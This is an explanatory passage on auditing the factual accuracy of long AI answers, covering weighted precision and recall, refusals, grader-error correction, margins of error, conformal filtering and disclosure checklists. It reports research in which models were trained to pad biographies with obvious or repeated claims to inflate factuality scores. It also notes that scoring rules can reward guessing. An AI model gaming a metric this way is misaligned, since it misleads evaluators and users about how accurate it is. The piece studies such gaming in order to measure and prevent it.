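| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She discovered polonium and radium | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She was born in Warsaw | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
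| Her sister Bronisława was a doctor | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

An answer that omits any one of the four facts has a plain recall of 75%, but its weighted recall is 65% if it omits the Nobel Prizes and 91% if it omits the sister.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models, all small or from 2024 and 2025, and concluded that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their results support this for biographies and LongForm, a collection of varied writing tasks. But on LongFact, which covers 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, had a recall of 44.4% and a precision of 28.6%. It made about eight claims for every fact on the list, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made about five. Gemini's recall was two points higher than GPT-4o-mini's, perhaps partly because of the extra claims, but its precision was ten points lower.

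The absolute figures are doubtful. Precision for biographies ranged from 6% to 14%, but human annotators had found support for 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies of the same 183 people. The retrieved passages probably lacked much of what the models correctly wrote. The list of expected facts comes from the same passages, so it may have gaps too. The relevance and salience ratings also overlap, because the prompt defines salience as importance for answering the question.

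*MAD-Fact* (2025) estimates the importance of claims without human or model ratings. Several strong models answer the question, a program pools their claims, and claims that more models mention get more weight. This method would give little weight to a rare but dangerous side effect that only one model mentioned, and a lot of weight to a popular misconception.

### Weighting errors by harm

Importance matters for errors as well as omissions. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compares two answers to a question about the number of planets. One gives the number as nine, and the other gives the right number but swaps Earth and Venus when listing the planets in order. The two answers have the same precision and recall, although only the first gets the number wrong.

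An auditor can weight each claim by the harm an error in it could cause. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes ten claims, one of which is false. The claim about the maximum dose has a weight of 10, and the other nine have a weight of 1 each. Unweighted precision is 90% whichever claim is false. Weighted precision is 47% (9/19) if the dose is wrong and 95% (18/19) if the year of the drug's approval is wrong.

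The weights are judgments about what matters, so the auditor should set them before seeing the verdicts and publish the unweighted score as well. Even a large weight can have little effect on the score of a long answer. If the answer with the wrong dose also made 90 harmless true claims, its weighted precision would rise from 47% to 91%, though a patient who followed it would be in just as much danger. It is therefore safer to report the number of errors that could cause serious harm separately.

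### Padding, and how Core removes it

A model can raise its precision by repeating itself or stating the obvious. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, give the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. Their program, Core, works between the splitter and the checker:

1. It takes the claims from any splitter and a short list of statements that are true of nearly every subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes".
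2. A language model estimates how probable each claim is, given those statements. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets about 3.
3. Core discards claims that follow from the background statements.
4. From the rest, it selects the set with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another. It also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from.

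Only the selected claims go to the checker. A splitter might produce four overlapping claims from "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1911", two of which are true. The longest claim entails the other three, so Core can keep only one. It will normally keep the longest because that is the least predictable. That claim is false, so the score falls from 50% to 0%. This removes the credit for "Curie won a prize", but one wrong detail also cancels the credit for any other true claim in the group.

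Jiang and colleagues trained two models to pad their writing. One was a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. For each, they trained one version to write uninformative biographies and another to write repetitive ones. They then scored the results with FActScore's method:

| Biographies | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
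| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher when it stated the obvious than Mistral did with its normal biographies. Repetition helped GPT-2 less, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before repeating it can raise the score.

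In a second experiment, the researchers took normal biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and mixed in padding. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals, but they never did when the researchers used Core.

Core can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. When SAFE checked the claims, Core lowered the score of ordinary biographies by 0.4 points and that of ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Scores with and without Core are therefore not comparable. The researchers tested whether padding still raised scores under Core, but did not compare its selections with human judgments of which claims matter. They acknowledge that other tricks for raising scores may still work.

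### When a model declines to answer

Min and colleagues left declined prompts out of the average. F1@K gives 0 to any answer without a supported claim, so a refusal scores the same as an answer that is entirely false. The choice between these methods can matter more than any difference in accuracy. Suppose Model X answers 40 of 100 questions with a precision of 95% and declines the rest, while Model Y answers all 100 with a precision of 80%. X leads by 95% to 80% if the auditor leaves out refusals, but Y leads by 80% to 38% if refusals count as 0.

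A test that gives no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" encourages guessing. Tom's Guide's *Study finds ChatGPT-5 is wrong about 1 in 4 times* describes an argument from OpenAI that hallucinations result directly from how developers train and evaluate models. An auditor can discourage guessing by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*c* for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains by answering only if

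$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The penalty should reflect how much worse a wrong answer is for the user than no answer, which depends on the subject.

Reporting the shares of questions that a model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined avoids having to choose a penalty. The share of correct answers isn't enough, because the model may have answered the other questions wrongly or declined them. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly. From that figure alone, its error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 29.8%. For a separate set of questions in 12 languages, the summary gives the share of wrong answers, which was 12.1%, the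 lowest of the models compared.

### Counting claims, answers or serious errors

Auditors combine results from many answers in three main ways. They can pool all the claims, calculate each answer's precision and average the results, or report the share of answers that contain an error. Take three invented answers:

| Answer | True claims | Precision | Serious error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 of 40 | 90% | No |
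| 2 | 2 of 5 | 40% | Yes |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 100% | No |

Pooling the claims gives a precision of 86% (43/50), while averaging over the answers gives 77%. The pooled figure is higher because the long answer contributes four fifths of the claims. Two of the three answers (67%) contain an error, and one (33%) contains a serious one. The pooled figure is useful for deciding how far to trust a claim picked at random, but someone who will act on a whole answer needs the share of answers with a serious error. FActScore and F1@K are averages over answers, so a false claim in an answer with five claims lowers FActScore eight times as much as one in an answer with 40.

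*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, counts whole answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 news answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

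The 45% figure is the share of answers with at least one significant problem, not the share of claims that were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, and an answer can be true and still cite the wrong page. About a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems. The figure also depends on the threshold for "significant", since 81% of answers had some kind of problem, as Reuters reported in *Leading AI assistants misrepresent news content in nearly half their responses* (2025).

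Averaging over the four assistants hides a large difference. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had them in less than 25%, so the overall figure of 31% doesn't describe any of the four. If the study included equal numbers of answers from each assistant, the other three averaged about 17%. Comparisons over time also need matching questions. An earlier BBC study found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. ASIS International points out that the comparable figure from the later study is 37%, not the 45% for all broadcasters.

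### What developers' figures count

News coverage often confuses the share of claims that are wrong with the share of answers that contain an error. In OpenAI's GPT-5 results, 9.6% of the claims by gpt-5-main, the faster of the two GPT-5 models, were incorrect. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) took this to mean that roughly one in ten responses could contain hallucinations. But the model averaged 5.9 correct claims per answer, or about 6.5 claims in total. If errors were independent, about 48% of answers would contain at least one incorrect claim. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to occur together. For whole answers, OpenAI reported only the share with a major error, 11.6%.

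OpenAI has also published relative figures. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. The share of claims that are hallucinated could have fallen from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%. The newer model may also make fewer hallucinated claims because it makes fewer claims per answer.

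For the hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI took conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It measured how often each model made any error and how often the model repeated the reported one, but the section gives no claim-level rate. OpenAI shows the results only in a chart and warns that the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the choice of conversations may exaggerate the improvement. Each conversation is in the test because an earlier model got something wrong. If that error was partly due to chance, even the same model would often avoid it on a second attempt. This would favour Astra over Sol if Sol's users reported many of the errors.

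Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers. The new version had higher factual error rates than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, again shown only in a chart. Its answers to health questions were about 12% shorter. Shorter answers have fewer chances for error, so where a measure counts answers rather than claims, accuracy per claim may have fallen more than the chart suggests.

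| Source | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 45% with a significant issue | Answers | Over 3,000 answers to news questions |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-main | 9.6% incorrect | Claims | All claims in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-main | 11.6% with a major error | Answers | The same set of answers |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Chart only | Answers with any error | Answers in conversations that users had flagged |
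| *Honesty & Hallucinations*, on Claude Mythos Preview | 70.2% correct | Questions | All questions in Google's SimpleQA Verified |

The table can't show which of these models is most accurate. A model that did better on one line might do worse on another, and the prompts range from ordinary requests to ones chosen for being hard.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Any of these scores can be wrong because the grader makes mistakes. An auditor who has measured the grader's error rates can correct for them. The grader's sensitivity is the share of supported claims that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If the grader accepts a share *q* of all claims, the best estimate of the true share is

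$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected precision is (0.90 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 93.3%. For every 1,000 claims, the results would be:

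| | Supported | Unsupported | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 887 | 13 | 900 |
| Grader rejects | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Total | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

The rows and columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. Nearly half of the apparent errors are true claims that the grader wrongly rejected. The correction also widens the gap between models. A second model with an observed precision of 85% has a corrected precision of 86.7%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 6.7.

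These results depend on accurate error rates, especially the sensitivity when most claims are true. If sensitivity were 0.98 instead of 0.95, the corrected precision would be 89.7%, lower than the observed 90%. Changing the specificity from 0.80 to 0.90 would raise the result by less than a point, to 94.1%. An observed precision of 96% would give an impossible 101%, which would suggest that the error rates don't apply to that set of answers.

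The error rates can also differ between models, for example if a grader is more lenient towards fluent writing or towards its own answers. The auditor should therefore have people label a random sample of claims from each model and estimate each model's rates separately.

### Why 4,000 claims are worth fewer

The usual formula for a margin of error assumes that each observation is independent. Claims from the same answer aren't, because a model that confuses two people will get many facts wrong in one biography. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how much more alike claims from the same answer are than claims from different answers. It is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if the claims in each answer are all true or all false. If every answer has *m* claims, the effective number of claims is

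$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

If a model makes 4,000 claims, 20 per answer, and verdicts within an answer have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent claims is 4,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1,380. At a precision of 90%, the 95% margin of error is then 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if all 4,000 claims were independent.

Adding answers helps more than making them longer. If the 4,000 claims came from 400 answers with ten claims each, they would be equivalent to about 2,100 independent claims. Twenty claims per answer is realistic for long answers. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore extracts an average of 23 claims from a 14-sentence answer and takes about 100 seconds to process it. At that speed, 200 answers would take five and a half hours.

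Answers vary in length, and the auditor doesn't know the correlation in advance. A bootstrap deals with both problems. The auditor draws answers at random from the audit, allowing repeats, until the new set has as many answers as the original, and then calculates the score for that set. The auditor repeats the draw and the calculation a thousand times or more and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The auditor should draw whole answers, not individual claims. If there are several answers to each question, the auditor should draw questions and keep all the answers to each one. To compare two models, the auditor should draw the same questions for both.

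The margin also has to include uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.95 comes from 300 supported claims that people labelled, and the specificity of 0.80 from 100 unsupported ones. For the corrected precision of 93.3%, the margins are:

| Sources of uncertainty | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 4,000 claims, treated as independent | ±1.2 points |
| 4,000 claims in 200 answers | ±2.1 points |
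| The same, plus uncertainty about the grader | ±3.8 points |

The first two margins are larger than before because the correction divides them by 0.75. With the last margin, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 89.5% to 97.1%. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the estimate of sensitivity, so labelling more claims by hand would reduce it more than collecting more answers.

### Removing doubtful claims with conformal filtering

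A developer can also improve the score by deleting doubtful claims before showing the answer. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* found that filtering claims by confidence was highly effective at making long answers more factual. A good measure of confidence was how well other sampled answers to the same prompt entailed each claim. The developer still has to choose how confident the model must be in a claim to keep it.

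Conformal filtering chooses the limit using answers that already have verdicts. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply it to systems that search several times before answering. They score each claim by how similar it is to a retrieved document and how similar that document is to the question. Then they proceed as follows:

1. For each answer in a calibration set, find the lowest limit that removes every unsupported claim. If the claims score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and only the second is unsupported, the limit has to be just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.4.
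2. Sort these limits and choose one high enough to work for the desired share of answers, such as 95%, with a small allowance for the size of the calibration set.
3. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below the chosen limit.

The guarantee applies to whole answers, so with a target of 95%, the probability that a new answer contains no unsupported claim after filtering is at least 95%. This probability is an average over questions, so it could be 99% on easy subjects and much lower on hard ones. The guarantee also requires the new questions to be exchangeable with those in the calibration set, which roughly means that they come from the same source. If the limit was chosen using trivia questions, the guarantee does not cover medical questions.

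An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of questions. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and the questions. Filtering with a 95% target raised the share to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of answers still contained any claims.

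In the combination where only 9.7% of answers had anything left after filtering, between 2.8% and 4.2% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim. That is 29% to 43% of the answers a user would see. Without filtering, the range across all the combinations was 24% to 44%, so in this case the filter may have met its target almost entirely by deleting answers. The score it uses may be part of the reason, since a claim that Curie won in 1910 is about as similar to her biography as one that says 1911.

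The guarantee also depends on the verdicts in the calibration set. Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write the answers and label the claims, then used its labels again to measure success. If the model accepts some false claims, the chosen limit will be too low, and the test won't show it. The guarantee is then only that 95% of answers will pass that model's grading. Each test also used only 60 questions. The researchers split these in half 100 times, so the 100 results are not independent.

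Anyone who audits a system that has such a filter should score what users see and report the shares of empty answers and deleted claims alongside precision.

### What a report must disclose

Someone who wants to reproduce a score needs to know every choice that went into it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, mention a proposal by other researchers for "audit cards", which would standardize what evaluators report, including how much access to the model they had. A claim-level audit needs more detail about its method:

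| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Selection rule | How the auditor chose the prompts, which sentences counted as claims, and what share the auditor dropped |
| Splitter | The model and its version, the full prompt with its examples, and whether the auditor merged repeated claims or used a filter such as Core |
| Context rule | What the tool could add to a claim, where it took the additions from, and what it did with ambiguous sentences |
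| Reference | The documents and their date, or the search engine, the number of queries and copies of the pages it returned |
| Grader | The model or people, the instructions and labels, and the sensitivity and specificity with the number of labelled claims behind each |
| Denominator | Whether the score counts claims, answers or questions, how it treats refusals and unverifiable claims, and the value and source of *K* or any weights |
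| Interval | The margin of error, whether it allows for claims from the same answer, and whether it includes uncertainty about the grader |

The report should also give the audited model's exact version and the dates of the test, because developers update models without renaming them. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch, and that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable.

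The most useful addition is a file with one row per claim, containing the original sentence, the extracted claim, the answer it came from, the evidence and the verdict. A reader who disagrees with the choice of denominator can then recalculate the score without repeating the audit.
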